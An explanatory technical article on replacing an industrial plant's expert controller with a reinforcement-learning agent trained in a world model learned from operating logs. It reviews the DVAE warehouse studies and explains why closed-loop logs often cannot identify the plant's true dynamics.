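# Replacing an industrial plant's expert controller with an agent trained only in a learned world model

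## The proposal and the plant it is meant for

Industrial control means steering a physical process, such as a chemical reactor, a furnace or a fleet of warehouse vehicles, by reading sensors and adjusting actuators. The physical system, including its sensors and actuators, is called the plant. In most installations, a program that engineers wrote by hand, called the expert controller, runs the plant. *Towards Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Industry-near Environments* (Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo, 2019) proposed replacing the expert controller of an automated warehouse with a learned one, called the agent. The agent would train only in a predictive model fitted to recordings of the expert controller at work, then take over that controller's inputs and outputs as a "drop-in replacement".

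### A plant that nobody may experiment on

The expert controllers considered in *Towards safe reinforcement-learning in industrial grid-warehousing* (Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo, 2020) consist of if-else rules and path-finding algorithms. Chemical plants more often use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loops, which compute a correction from the present error, its running sum and its rate of change. Andersen and colleagues see merit in rule-based controllers because engineers can write safety bounds directly into the code. But the rules do not adapt when the plant changes, every modification requires extensive new testing, and in a complicated plant nobody can expect hand-written rules to be optimal.

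Trying other actions on the plant and keeping the ones that work is rarely feasible. In *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023) point out that experiments on such plants often require a halt in production and take a long time because the plants respond slowly. Bulk chemical producers have profit margins too small to absorb the loss. A malfunction during an experiment can also endanger people or spoil the product.

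These plants do have logs of sensor readings and control actions from normal operation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) note that process historians, the databases in which plants store their measurements, hold records of many start-ups and product changes under different operators and controller tunings. The proposal is an attempt to build a better controller from these records.

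### Which layer of control the agent would take over

An industrial plant usually has several controllers arranged in layers. In the hierarchy Himmel and colleagues describe, an optimiser at the top picks the most profitable operating point every few hours or days. A supervisory controller below it steers the plant towards that point. A regulatory layer of direct loops at the bottom, typically PID, adjusts valves and heaters within seconds and counteracts fast disturbances.

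The safety function belongs to a separate protective system, which brings the plant to a safe state whatever the controller does. Summers's *The evolution of plant automation* lists its duties as protecting people, the environment and assets against unsafe conditions. As E2G's *Engineering 101* explains, the safety system exists because the control system can fail, so engineers keep the two independent. If they shared a sensor or a valve, one fault could disable both. Relief valves, dikes and emergency response provide further protection if the safety system fails too. Industry standards let operators claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary control system, according to Chemical Processing's *Designing Instrumentation and Control for Process Safety*.

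The safety function is therefore not a candidate for replacement, which leaves the supervisory layer and the direct loops. Replacement is much harder to justify in the direct loops. A supervisory agent sends set-points, which are target values for the existing loops. Engineers can limit the range and rate of change of each set-point and check that the loops handle every permitted value, without knowing anything about the agent. An agent in the direct layer moves the actuators itself, with only the safety function to protect the plant, so engineers have to show that its action is safe in every state the plant can reach. Removing the old controller also removes the safe bounds that engineers wrote into it, unless someone rebuilds them outside the agent.

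A milder option is to keep the trusted controller. Gu and Hernandez (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a learning agent to find good operating parameters on a simulated industrial benchmark and fed them to a simple tuned PID controller. The controller then matched the best agent's performance with the reliability of a classical loop. Public guidance also leans toward keeping traditional control. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, covers machine learning at every level of a plant, but most of its examples for the operational levels are monitoring, prediction and advice. CISA urges caution with systems that directly influence control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and asks for a mechanism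 that reverts to traditional automation. Replacing the controller with an agent that directly controls the plant departs sharply from this advice.

### States, actions, rewards and a small example

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that the proposal draws on, describes control as a sequence of decisions. At each time step t, the plant is in a state s, a list of numbers such as temperatures and flows. The controller chooses an action a, such as a valve position. The plant then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and yields a reward r, a number that scores how well the plant is running. The next state is given as a probability because disturbances make outcomes uncertain. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reactor at medium temperature,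 where high coolant flow lowers the temperature to low with probability 0.9 and leaves it at medium with probability 0.1.

A policy, written π, is the rule that turns what a controller observes into an action. The expert controller has one, and so does the agent. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over disturbances, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Chan and colleagues use γ = 0.9 with half-hour steps, so a reward five hours away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Control engineers often write the same problem with costs to minimise.

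Constraints are limits that must hold regardless of reward, such as a maximum temperature. The usual mathematical treatment bounds the expected total of violations. Bloor and colleagues stress that this still permits individual violations, while process plants typically need the limit to hold at every step.

A plant with a single variable is enough to show most of the difficulties. Let x be the deviation of a temperature from its target, u the heating correction and w a disturbance, such as a change in the feed. The next deviation is

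x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u + w, with w between −0.2 and 0.2,

and the size of x must never exceed 1. Left alone, a tenth of any deviation fades at each step, but a persistent disturbance could still push x as far as 0.2/0.1 = 2, twice the limit. The expert controller sets u = −0.4x. Substituting this gives x′ = 0.7x + w. From any permitted x the next value is at most 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 in size, so the limit holds forever, and in the long run the deviation stays within 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

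This expert is safe but not optimal. Suppose the reward is −x², with no penalty for heating. The best policy is then u = −1.8x, which cancels the predictable part of the deviation and leaves x′ = w, at most 0.2 in size. If the disturbance averages zero and is independent from step to step, the mean squared deviation falls to 51% of the expert's. If the reward also penalised heating, the best policy would correct deviations less strongly.

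### The four steps

A world model is a learned model that predicts the plant's next state, and usually the reward, from the current state and an action. The prediction must depend on the action. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes from the term any model that generates a plausible future without predicting how the future changes under different actions. For the temperature plant, a world model could consist of just two estimated numbers in place of 0.9 and 0.5, plus a description of w.

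The proposal then runs as follows.

1. **Observe.** The expert controller runs the plant as usual while a recorder stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. **Model.** Engineers fit a world model to these logs.
3. **Train.** The agent chooses actions, the world model supplies the consequences, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return.
4. **Replace.** The agent takes over the expert controller's inputs and outputs.

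An imagined rollout is the sequence of states and rewards that the world model produces in step three. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves the word "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment. In the temperature plant, a rollout might start from a recorded x = 0.5. The agent tries u = −0.9, and the model computes 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, adds a random disturbance of 0.1, and returns x′ = 0.1 with a reward of −0.01. The agent then acts again from there. Because none of these actions reach the live plant, this is offline training, which means learning from logs alone.

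Andersen and colleagues also let the agent keep learning on the live plant after the swap. This gives up the condition that motivated the proposal, and a plant owner should treat it as a separate decision. The researchers tested the idea only in simulated environments, including a warehouse and computer games, but others have used the same approach for physical machines. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026) describes identifying a model of the robot from a fixed dataset, freezing it, and optimising the policy without interacting with the hardware.

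### How it differs from simulators, copying and predictive control

Engineers have long trained and tested controllers in hand-built simulators. These simulators use equations from physics and chemistry, so under suitable assumptions they extrapolate to conditions the plant has never seen. Himmel and colleagues argue that the equations require deep process knowledge and that maintaining them is often uneconomic. A learned model requires less of that knowledge, but there is little reason to expect it to be accurate outside the range of the logs it was trained on. There is much less reason to use one where a good simulator already exists. The method in *HOFLON* (2025) is meant for the common case of a plant that has rich records of past operation but neither a first-principles model nor a high-fidelity simulator.

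Behaviour cloning is simpler still: it fits a policy that reproduces the recorded actions. On the temperature plant, it recovers the expert's rule, u = −0.4x, with some fitting error. The best evidence that imagined rollouts can do better than cloning comes from a video game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained agents for Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no access to the game during training. A cloned agent built on a large vision-language model crafted an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Their agent, which started from cloning and then trained in imagination, crafted one in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. It was also faster and more successful than their own cloned policy. The result shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence about whether a given plant's logs will support it, because a single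 fixed controller produces much less varied data than human players do.

Model predictive control (MPC) comes closest to the proposal, because it also relies on a predictive model. While the plant is running, an MPC searches at every step for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost that keeps all predicted states within their limits. It then applies the first action, measures the plant again and repeats the search. At x = 0.5, a one-step MPC for the temperature plant would choose u to minimise (0.45 + 0.5u)² while keeping 0.45 + 0.5u within ±0.8, which leaves room for the disturbance. The agent does its searching beforehand, during training. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls this amortising the cost of planning into training, and says such policies make fast decisions at run time without explicit search.

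The agent's speed is useful where MPC's search is slow. Bloor and colleagues name discrete choices and highly nonlinear models as hard cases for MPC, but they count explicit handling of constraints as its major advantage. An engineer who wants a tighter temperature limit changes one number in an MPC, whereas the agent may need retraining. Anyone who has finished step two can try both approaches. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) uses a learned model both to train policies and to run MPC. A plant owner has good reason to ask for that comparison before accepting an agent.

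### The case for the proposal, and what it takes for granted

The strongest argument for training in a world model is that it avoids trial and error on the plant. An untrained agent makes its worst mistakes early, and here it makes them in a computer. Training is also faster. The agents compared on control tasks in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) each trained for a million steps. The reactor that Chan and colleagues study is sampled every half hour, so a million live steps would take 57 years. A world model can run those steps as fast as the computer allows, and the logs needed to build it often already exist.

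The possible gain over an expert controller varies from plant to plant. Chan and colleagues recorded 100 start-ups of a simulated reactor under conventional control, with an average total reward of 10,414. A controller that learned from those records by estimating returns directly, without a world model, reached a median of 13,464. However, the recorded start-ups used randomly drawn controller settings, which made their average easier to beat and the data more varied. In the four-tank level-control task of Berthelot and colleagues, the hand-tuned expert already earned 98% as much as an agent trained from scratch on the task itself. An owner whose controller is that good would take on all the risk of a replacement for a gain of about 2%.

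Each step also rests on assumptions, and a failure in an early one passes unnoticed into the later ones.

| Step | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Observe | The logs contain everything the next state depends on, including the action the actuator really carried out. The plant has not changed since. The expert's actions vary enough to reveal their effects. |
| Model | Predictions are accurate in the states the agent will visit, and stay accurate over many steps. The reward measures what the operators want. |
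| Train | The agent scores well because of how the plant behaves, and not because of errors in the model. Training takes the constraints into account. |
| Replace | The agent receives the same signals, at the same rate and with the same delays, as in training. No other part of the plant depends on habits of the old controller. Operators can switch back. |

Several of these are doubtful from the start. Himmel and colleagues warn that historical data often no longer represent the plant, because equipment fouls and ages and engineers modify it. Bloor and colleagues observe that most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always give the same action in the same state. In the temperature plant, every record with x = 0.5 therefore shows u = −0.2. The best action there is −0.9, but the logs contain no example of it in that state. The proposal's promised gain comes from actions the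 expert never took, and the agent has only the world model's predictions to judge them by.

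## The warehouse study that proposed a drop-in replacement

Andersen and colleagues, at the University of Agder in Norway, developed the proposal for automated storage and retrieval systems. In the type they studied, containers of goods are stacked in a cube, and robot vehicles called taxis drive over the top to pick up goods and carry them to delivery points. In 2019 the researchers knew of no published work that used reinforcement learning to control such vehicles.

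The 2019 paper uses the phrase "drop-in replacement" in a diagram caption, which also sets two conditions. The model's error must become "sufficiently low" before the agent trains on the model, and the agent must then reach "some performance threshold" before it replaces the expert controller. The paper gives no number for either condition, so an engineer cannot tell from it when a replacement would be ready.

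### How the Dreaming Variational Autoencoder works

The researchers called their method the Dreaming Variational Autoencoder (DVAE), using "dreaming" to mean imagined rollouts. The 2019 version is DVAE-2, and Andersen and colleagues described another version in 2020, also called DVAE. The method follows the four steps described earlier. Its distinctive part is the world model, which makes each prediction in three stages.

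1. An encoder compresses each state and action into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The encoder is usually half of a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses the input and the other reconstructs it. For an empty grid with one vehicle, two numbers are enough, one for the row and one for the column.
2. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, reads the latest embeddings.
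3. Two decoders convert its output into a predicted next state and a predicted reward. Training reduces the gap between these predictions and the recordings.

The agent can learn from these predictions with any standard algorithm. The 2020 version uses a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q(s, a), the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each imagined step, training moves the estimate towards r̂ + γ max Q(ŝ′, a′), where r̂ is the predicted reward, ŝ′ is the predicted next state, and the maximum is over next actions a′. DVAE-2 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions directly, in small steps. In the 2020 version, the trained agent gradually takes over from the expert controller, depending on how often the agent enters catastrophic states.

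The 2020 paper describes the start of a rollout in two incompatible ways. In the pseudocode, each rollout starts from a state in the expert's recordings, so the agent never acts on the plant. In the text, the agent sends its first action to the real environment, and the model simulates the rest from the resulting state. Only the first is offline training. In the second, every imagined rollout requires one live action by an agent that is still learning.

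### Two safety terms and an assumption about untried actions

The 2020 version adds two terms that should make the agent cautious. The first comes from risk-directed exploration, a technique that steers an agent away from actions with uncertain or poor outcomes. The risk of an action is

Risk(s, a) = w·H(s, a) − (1 − w)·E[G] / max |E[G]|

G is the discounted return, and the maximum is over all actions in that state. H is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the agent chooses almost at random. The weight w, between 0 and 1, balances the two parts. The algorithm then scores each action as α·Risk(s, a) + (1 − α)·π(a | s), where a higher α is supposed to make the agent more cautious.

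The risk term in this score has the wrong sign as printed. If two actions have equal entropy and expected returns of +1 and −1, and w is 0.01, their risks are about −0.99 and +0.99, so adding the risk favours the worse action. Subtracting it would produce the behaviour the researchers describe.

The second term is negated curiosity. In other reinforcement learning work, curiosity is a bonus for reaching states that the agent's model predicts badly, which encourages exploration. Andersen and colleagues instead wanted the agent to stay where the model predicts well. They define curiosity as half the squared difference between the features of the predicted and real next states. The printed formula adds this quantity too, although the text says the agent should minimise it. The reported failures fell as α rose, so the code probably used the correct signs, but anyone reimplementing the method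 from the paper should reverse both signs.

Even with its sign corrected, the curiosity term requires the real next state, which does not exist in an imagined rollout. The agent therefore cannot use it to detect that the model is wrong about an action the expert never took. On the live plant, the agent can measure the error only after acting. Later methods estimate the error in advance from how much several models' predictions differ.

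The researchers also assume that an action is unsafe in a given state unless the logs show the expert choosing it there. This is a cautious way to read the logs, but it conflicts with the purpose of the replacement. In the temperature plant described earlier, the expert always sets u = −0.4x, so the better action u = −1.8x would count as unsafe however long the recording ran. In a warehouse with many vehicles, the exact same state rarely occurs twice, so almost every alternative would also count as unsafe.

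An agent that strictly obeyed these labels could only copy the expert, while one that ignored them would get no protection from them. The published pseudocode never uses the labels, so it is unclear how far they restricted the agents in the experiments.

### The 2019 experiments

The researchers tested DVAE-2 in Deep Warehouse, a simulator they wrote and released as open source. It runs about 1,000 times as fast as real time on a single processor core. Vehicles can speed up, slow down and move in any direction, including diagonally. The main experiment used 20 vehicles on a 30-by-30 grid, all running the same policy. The score was the number of tasks completed in an episode. Over 150,000 game steps, DVAE-2 learned faster and scored higher than DQN and PPO agents trained directly in the simulator.

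The other three tests were less favourable to DVAE-2. In Deep RTS, a strategy game in which the agent harvests wood, DVAE-2 needed fewer samples, but PPO reached a better score. DQN performed best in Deep Line Wars, another strategy game. On CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, DVAE-2 and PPO performed about equally. The paper nevertheless concludes that DVAE-2 did at least as well as PPO in every scenario, which contradicts its own Deep RTS result.

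Andersen and colleagues also found that shorter imagined rollouts gave better policies but required more real data. The computation required rose steeply with the size of the warehouse. The researchers trained the model for a 5 by 5 grid in five minutes on two consumer graphics cards, but for the larger environments they moved to hardware with more than 40 times the computing power.

### Does the prediction error grow exponentially?

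The 2020 experiments used ASRS-Lab, a simulator with the same layout and controls as Deep Warehouse. A vehicle receives an order, drives to the goods and delivers them. It can hit other vehicles or the edge of the grid along the way. In 14 environments, the researchers measured how error accumulates when the model predicts from its own predictions instead of new observations. They concluded that the error grows exponentially with the number of steps.

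Their own figures do not support exponential growth, which would multiply the error by the same factor every 25 steps. For the 41 by 41 warehouse, the error grows by a factor of 3.5 between steps 25 and 50, 2.4 between steps 50 and 75, and 1.7 between steps 75 and 100. The factor falls like this in all 14 environments. Growth with the square of the horizon fits the warehouse errors much better, as the table shows. Both calculated columns start from the reported error at 10 steps, and the exponential curve also passes through the reported error at 100.

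| Steps ahead | Reported error, 41 by 41 warehouse | Growth with the square | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 2.98 | 2.69 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 10.50 | 10.75 | 3.33 |
| 75 | 25.06 | 24.19 | 11.97 |
| 100 | 43.02 | 43.00 | 43.02 |

One possible reason is that the error is cumulative. If each further prediction is worse than the last by a constant amount, the total error grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. But Andersen and colleagues explain that an error of 32 means 32 by 32 wrong pixels, so the number of wrong pixels grows with about the fourth power of the number of steps, which is steep but not exponential.

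The difference matters when an engineer chooses how far ahead to let the agent train. With error growing as the square of the horizon, cutting the horizon from 100 steps to 40 reduces the error by 84%, to about 7 for the large warehouse. It is harder to say whether 7 is good enough, because misplacing a vehicle by one cell changes only a few pixels but can determine whether the model predicts a collision.

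The paper is inconsistent about the longest predictions. In the conclusion, the researchers describe sequences of up to 100 frames as accurate enough for pretraining, but in the results section they report that every pixel in Deep RTS was wrong by frame 100. They pretrained with a horizon of 40.

### What the 2020 agents achieved

Pretraining lasted 2 million steps in rollouts of 40 steps each. By the researchers' count, this required only 50,000 steps in the real environment, one for each rollout, far fewer than training entirely in the real environment would take. But if these steps were live actions, a reactor sampled every half hour would need almost three years to carry them out.

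The pretrained agents then trained for up to another million steps in the simulator that stood in for the real warehouse, and earned rewards comparable to those of DQN and PPO. This tests whether a world model gives an agent a head start, a weaker claim than the one in the 2019 caption. A test of a drop-in replacement would freeze the policy after offline training, give it control, and measure its performance from the first action. The paper concedes that limiting the prediction horizon prevents fully offline training.

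Training was also unstable. In Deep Line Wars, which the researchers ran 100 times, the two less cautious configurations (α = 0.7 and α = 0.5) diverged (learning broke down), and the researchers stopped them before a million steps. They name instability as the biggest challenge for safety-critical uses and report that the method needs extensive tuning for each environment. Tuning in a simulator takes only computing time, but a plant owner has no equivalent place to find out which settings work.

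A negative reward marked a catastrophic state, so the researchers compared safety by counting how often each agent received one during training. They averaged the counts over 100 trials of 1,000 episodes in each environment. DVAE failed less often than DQN and PPO in most environments. It failed least with more cautious settings, but with those it learned more slowly and sometimes settled on a poor policy.

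These results suggest that the method makes learning safer, but they do not show which part is responsible, because DVAE had both the pretraining and the safety terms, while DQN and PPO had neither. The paper does not include an agent with pretraining but no safety terms, which would have separated the two effects.

### The missing comparison with the expert

Neither paper reports how the expert controller performed. The experts supplied the training data, and the 2020 paper says a sufficiently trained agent can replace them "with comparable performance", but both papers compare performance only between learning agents. The closest either comes to an expert baseline is a remark in the 2019 paper that an agent delivering 300 packages would beat many handcrafted algorithms. The paper gives no source for that figure and no score for a handcrafted algorithm in the same warehouse.

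This omission leaves the central claim untested. An owner deciding whether to replace a controller needs to know whether the agent moves more goods than the current program without causing more collisions. Beating DQN does not show this, because nobody would install an untrained DQN agent in a working warehouse. The failure rates have the same problem. The researchers describe the expert as already safe, so an agent could fail far less often than DQN and still fail more often than the expert.

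The evidence is weakened further because all the experiments were run in simulators. The researchers acknowledge that Deep Warehouse does not behave exactly like a real system, and the 2020 paper notes that a process that is deterministic in simulation becomes random in the real world. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about sensor faults, communication delays or worn wheels. They show that a neural network can imitate a simulator well enough to speed up learning in that simulator.

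### Open questions and the doctoral thesis

Andersen and colleagues ended the 2019 paper with three questions they considered essential for safe deployment. They asked how to keep the agent within defined safety boundaries and how it would act in a situation its data didn't cover, such as a fire or a collision between vehicles. They also asked whether agents whose policies keep changing can work well together.

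The last question is especially difficult for a replacement because each vehicle's environment includes the other 19. The recordings show how traffic flows when the expert controller drives all 20. When the agent takes over the whole fleet, the traffic changes, and a model of the old traffic may no longer apply.

The 2020 safety terms only partly answer the first question, because they discourage dangerous actions without ruling them out. In a conference paper, *Safer Reinforcement Learning for Agents in Industrial Grid-Warehousing*, Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2020) added external knowledge to the constraints and risk-directed exploration. They reported a substantially lower risk of catastrophic states than model-free algorithms, with comparable performance. During unseen events, negated curiosity should steer a deployed agent away from unfamiliar states, but neither the 2019 nor the 2020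 journal experiments included a fire or a similar emergency.

Andersen defended a doctoral thesis on this work in April 2022. It presents four model-based algorithms, two of them aimed at safety, and six game environments for testing them (University of Agder, 2022). One of the algorithms, ORACLE, learns more complex dynamics than DVAE and suits visually detailed games such as StarCraft II, but users must balance training time against how much detail the model can represent. According to the university, the work lowered failure rates during training without unrealistically restricting the learning goals.

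The thesis brought the idea closer to industry but did not report a replacement at a working plant. According to the University of Agder's article *Computer games for researchers to develop AI*, Andersen had been in contact with AutoStore, which sells automated warehouses. The article also mentions tests in industrial settings where early detection of faulty production is crucial, a different task from controlling vehicles. In the article, Andersen described the algorithm as "a small step in the right direction".

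## Checking whether the logs can support a model

Before building a world model, engineers should check whether the effects of actions can be estimated from the logs. Even years of recordings may not be enough, because a consistent controller always responds to the same state in the same way, so the effect of its action can't be separated from what the plant would have done anyway. More recordings of the same kind don't solve this problem.

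### Three models that fit the same logs

The temperature plant follows x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u + w, but its engineers do not know the two numbers. They fit a model x′ = ax + bu + w, where a is the share of a deviation that remains after one step and b is the effect of heating. Because the expert always sets u = −0.4x, every record obeys

x′ = (a − 0.4b)x + w.

The logs therefore show only that x shrinks to 0.7x, apart from the disturbance. Every pair (a, b) with a − 0.4b = 0.7 fits them equally well. An agent trained in a model with one of these pairs learns to cancel the predicted deviation by setting u = −(a/b)x.

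| Model (a, b) | Prediction under the expert | Agent's rule | Result on the true plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.7x | u = −1.8x | 0 |
| (1.1, 1.0) | 0.7x | u = −1.1x | 0.35x |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.7x | u = +x | 1.4x |

Both numbers in the (1.1, 1.0) model are wrong, but an agent trained in it would still beat the expert, with a mean squared deviation 42% lower. In the (0.5, −0.5) model, heating lowers the temperature, so the agent heats a plant that is already too hot. The plant's true deviation then grows by a factor of 1.4 at each step and, starting from 0.1, passes the limit of 1 at the seventh step even without any disturbance. Testing the models on logs held back from the fitting would not expose the error, because all three make identical predictions while the expert is in control.

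A wrong sign is plausible. When many solutions fit equally well, common least-squares routines return the one with the smallest coefficients. Here, those coefficients are a = 0.60 and b = −0.24, and an agent trained in that model would multiply every deviation by 2.15.

Engee's *Closed-loop identification*, a worked example in a modelling platform's documentation, shows the same failure in simulation. The plant also keeps 0.9 of its state from one step to the next, and the controller sets u = −0.5x. Estimates from 8,000 samples were as bad as those from 80. Adding a sine wave to the action fixed the estimates from two of the three methods, and adding a random signal fixed all three. A weak random signal under stronger feedback still gave poor results.

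Physical knowledge can sometimes replace the missing variation. If engineers know from the heat losses that a = 0.9, then b must be 0.5. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a simulated heat exchanger with a constant set-point. The full model could not be recovered from the logs, but the heat-transfer coefficient, which falls as deposits build up, could be estimated given the energy-balance equations and all the other constants. The proof assumes a proportional controller, which responds only to the present error.

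### What makes the recorded actions informative

Suppose engineers retuned the expert at some point, and the logs also contain a period with u = −0.8x. In that period, x shrinks to 0.5x. There are now two equations:

a − 0.4b = 0.7
a − 0.8b = 0.5

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4b = 0.2, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. In practice, the gains have to differ enough to keep the error in b small. If each measured shrinkage factor may be off by 0.01, the error in b is at most 0.05 with these gains. With gains of 0.40 and 0.45, the error could reach 0.4, almost as large as b.

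Set-point changes also reveal b if operators make them for reasons unrelated to the plant's condition, such as a production schedule. When operators move the target by r, the expert sets u = −0.4(x − r), and the plant follows x′ = 0.7x + 0.2r + w. The coefficient of r is 0.4b, which again gives b = 0.5.

A controller with memory can make the logs informative even when the set-point is constant. A PI controller also responds to the accumulated error, so two records with the same x can contain different actions. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) works out when a fixed linear controller is enough to make the logs informative without an outside signal. *Informative data* (Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković) works out how much variation the set-point must supply when the controller alone is not enough.

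Their result compares the memory of the controller with that of the model. Let the model predict from n_a past outputs and n_b past inputs. Let the controller use n_x past errors, besides the present one, and n_y of its own past actions. With a constant set-point, the logs are informative exactly when n_x ≥ n_a or n_y ≥ n_b. Otherwise, the set-point must vary with a richness of at least

min(n_a − n_x, n_b − n_y).

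Richness is roughly a count of frequencies, in which a step counts as one and a sine wave as two. The temperature model has n_a = n_b = 1. The proportional expert has n_x = n_y = 0, so it fails the test, but a single set-point step would give the logs enough richness. A PI controller has n_x = n_y = 1 and passes. More flexible models need more variation in the logs. With a PID controller, which has n_x = 2 and n_y = 1, a model with ten past outputs and ten past inputs would need a richness of 8, or four sine waves.

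Engineers may not need to move every set-point in a plant with several inputs. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, by Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, disproved the earlier belief that they must.

A delay between an action and its effect also helps. If heating took one extra step to act, the temperature plant would follow x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u₋₁ + w, where u₋₁ is the previous action. That action depends on the previous deviation, not the present one, so the engineers can estimate the effect of heating separately from the effect of the present deviation. But they must know the delay, because the ambiguity returns if the model also allows an immediate effect.

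These conditions establish that an answer exists, but the estimate can still be imprecise. In *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, Shardt and Huang simulated a heated tank with a 30-second delay under PI and PID control. They estimated the tank's time constant, a measure of how slowly it responds. The true value was 200 seconds. With one set-point step in the data, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 5.5 seconds. Without the step, it was 90 seconds, even after they had discarded all estimates above 400 seconds.

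### Why feedback biases common estimates

Informative logs can still produce a wrong model. Most estimation methods assume that the inputs are unrelated to the disturbances. Feedback breaks this assumption because the controller changes the inputs when a disturbance moves the temperature. In *Identification of processes in closed loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1977) attributed the confusion about data collected under feedback to the failure of certain common methods.

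One of these is spectral analysis, which compares how the input and output vary at each frequency. With a constant set-point, this method returns the negative inverse of the controller, which follows from the closed-loop equations in Enqvist's lecture in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*. In the temperature plant, the controller u = −0.4x leads to the estimate x = −2.5u, which implies that heating cools the plant. One unit of steady heating actually raises the temperature by 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

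Predicting the next state from the present state and action avoids that mistake, but slow disturbances can still bias the result. Suppose half of each disturbance carries over to the next step, as it might when a cold feed lasts for a while. If the true shrinkage factor is c and the carry-over is ρ, least squares estimates the factor as (c + ρ)/(1 + cρ). For the two expert gains, this gives 0.89 instead of 0.7 and 0.80 instead of 0.5. Solving the two equations then gives a = 0.98 and b = 0.22. An agent trained in this model would set u = −4.4x, and the true plant would follow x′ = −1.3x + w, overshooting further at each step. The controller would be unstable, even though the same two periods of logs identified the plant perfectly when disturbances did not carry over.

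The usual remedy is to model the disturbance as well as the plant. Enqvist explains that prediction-error methods, which choose the model with the smallest one-step errors, converge to the truth despite feedback if the data are informative and the model can represent both the plant and the disturbance. *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999) analyses how to set up the disturbance model so that the bias disappears. In the temperature plant, adding the previous state and action as inputs to the model is enough. Real disturbances may need a much longer history. In one of Enqvist's examples, a model with the correct plant structure but too simple a disturbance model was biased even with 10,000 samples, while one that used 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs was fairly accurate.

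If the logs include the set-point, a two-stage method can avoid the need for the disturbance model. Engineers first estimate the part of each action that the set-point caused, then use only that part as the input. They can also model how the whole loop responds to the set-point, then use the known controller to work back to a model of the plant. This is attractive for an expert controller because the owner has its code. However, Enqvist warns that any mismatch between the assumed controller and the real one, such as a valve reaching its limit, reduces accuracy. Both methods usually give less precise estimates than a good direct fit.

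Neural networks have the same problem. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues point out in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) that fitting a model directly to closed-loop data can fail to recover the true system, even with infinite data. Their alternative requires a known controller and a test signal injected into the loop, so passive logs alone are not enough.

This problem gets worse as the expert controller gets better. Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues (2015) show in *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data* that, with a constant set-point and a given error in the disturbance model, the bias shrinks only if disturbances have more influence on the input, which conflicts with the purpose of a controller that suppresses disturbances. In their experience, data recorded at a constant set-point very rarely lead to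 useful models, even very simple ones.

### Causes missing from the logs

Operators and controllers often act on information that is missing from the logs. An operator may hear a pump straining or read a laboratory result, and a control program may use a sensor that is not connected to the historian. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (Van den Hof, Dankers and Weerts, 2017) defines a confounding variable as an unmeasured variable that affects both the input and the output. Such a variable creates a correlation between them that the plant's dynamics did not produce.

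Suppose the expert in the temperature plant can measure the incoming feed and partly compensates for it by setting u = −0.4x − w. The historian stores x and u but not w. Substituting for w gives

x′ = 0.5x − 0.5u.

The dangerous (0.5, −0.5) model is now the only one that fits, and it matches every record exactly. The expert heats when cold feed is on its way, but not enough to stop the temperature from falling, so heating appears to cause cooling. The action also varies a good deal for any given x, so these logs would pass a check that only measured variation.

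Storing the feed measurement removes the confounding but does not make the logs informative, because the action is then an exact function of x and w, which leaves b undetermined again. Independent set-point changes solve both problems. A change of 1 in the set-point moves u by 0.4 and x′ by 0.2, so b = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 regardless of the feed. Van den Hof and colleagues use this principle in their projection method, which keeps only the part of each input explained by known external signals.

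Researchers have recently tried to correct for hidden causes without such signals. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) consider an expert who sees a context z that the logs omit. Their method uses past and present observations as stand-ins for z to recover the average reward that a new policy would earn. It requires z to persist over time, so it might suit an ageing catalyst but not a disturbance that is drawn afresh at every step.

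The method does not recover the true effect of actions on the next state. The transition model it learns is

p(x′ | x, u) = Σ p(x′ | x, z, u) p(z | x, u),

where the sum runs over the possible contexts. The last factor describes the contexts in which the expert chose action u. An agent that does not see z will choose u in a different mix of contexts, so the prediction can be wrong as soon as it takes over.

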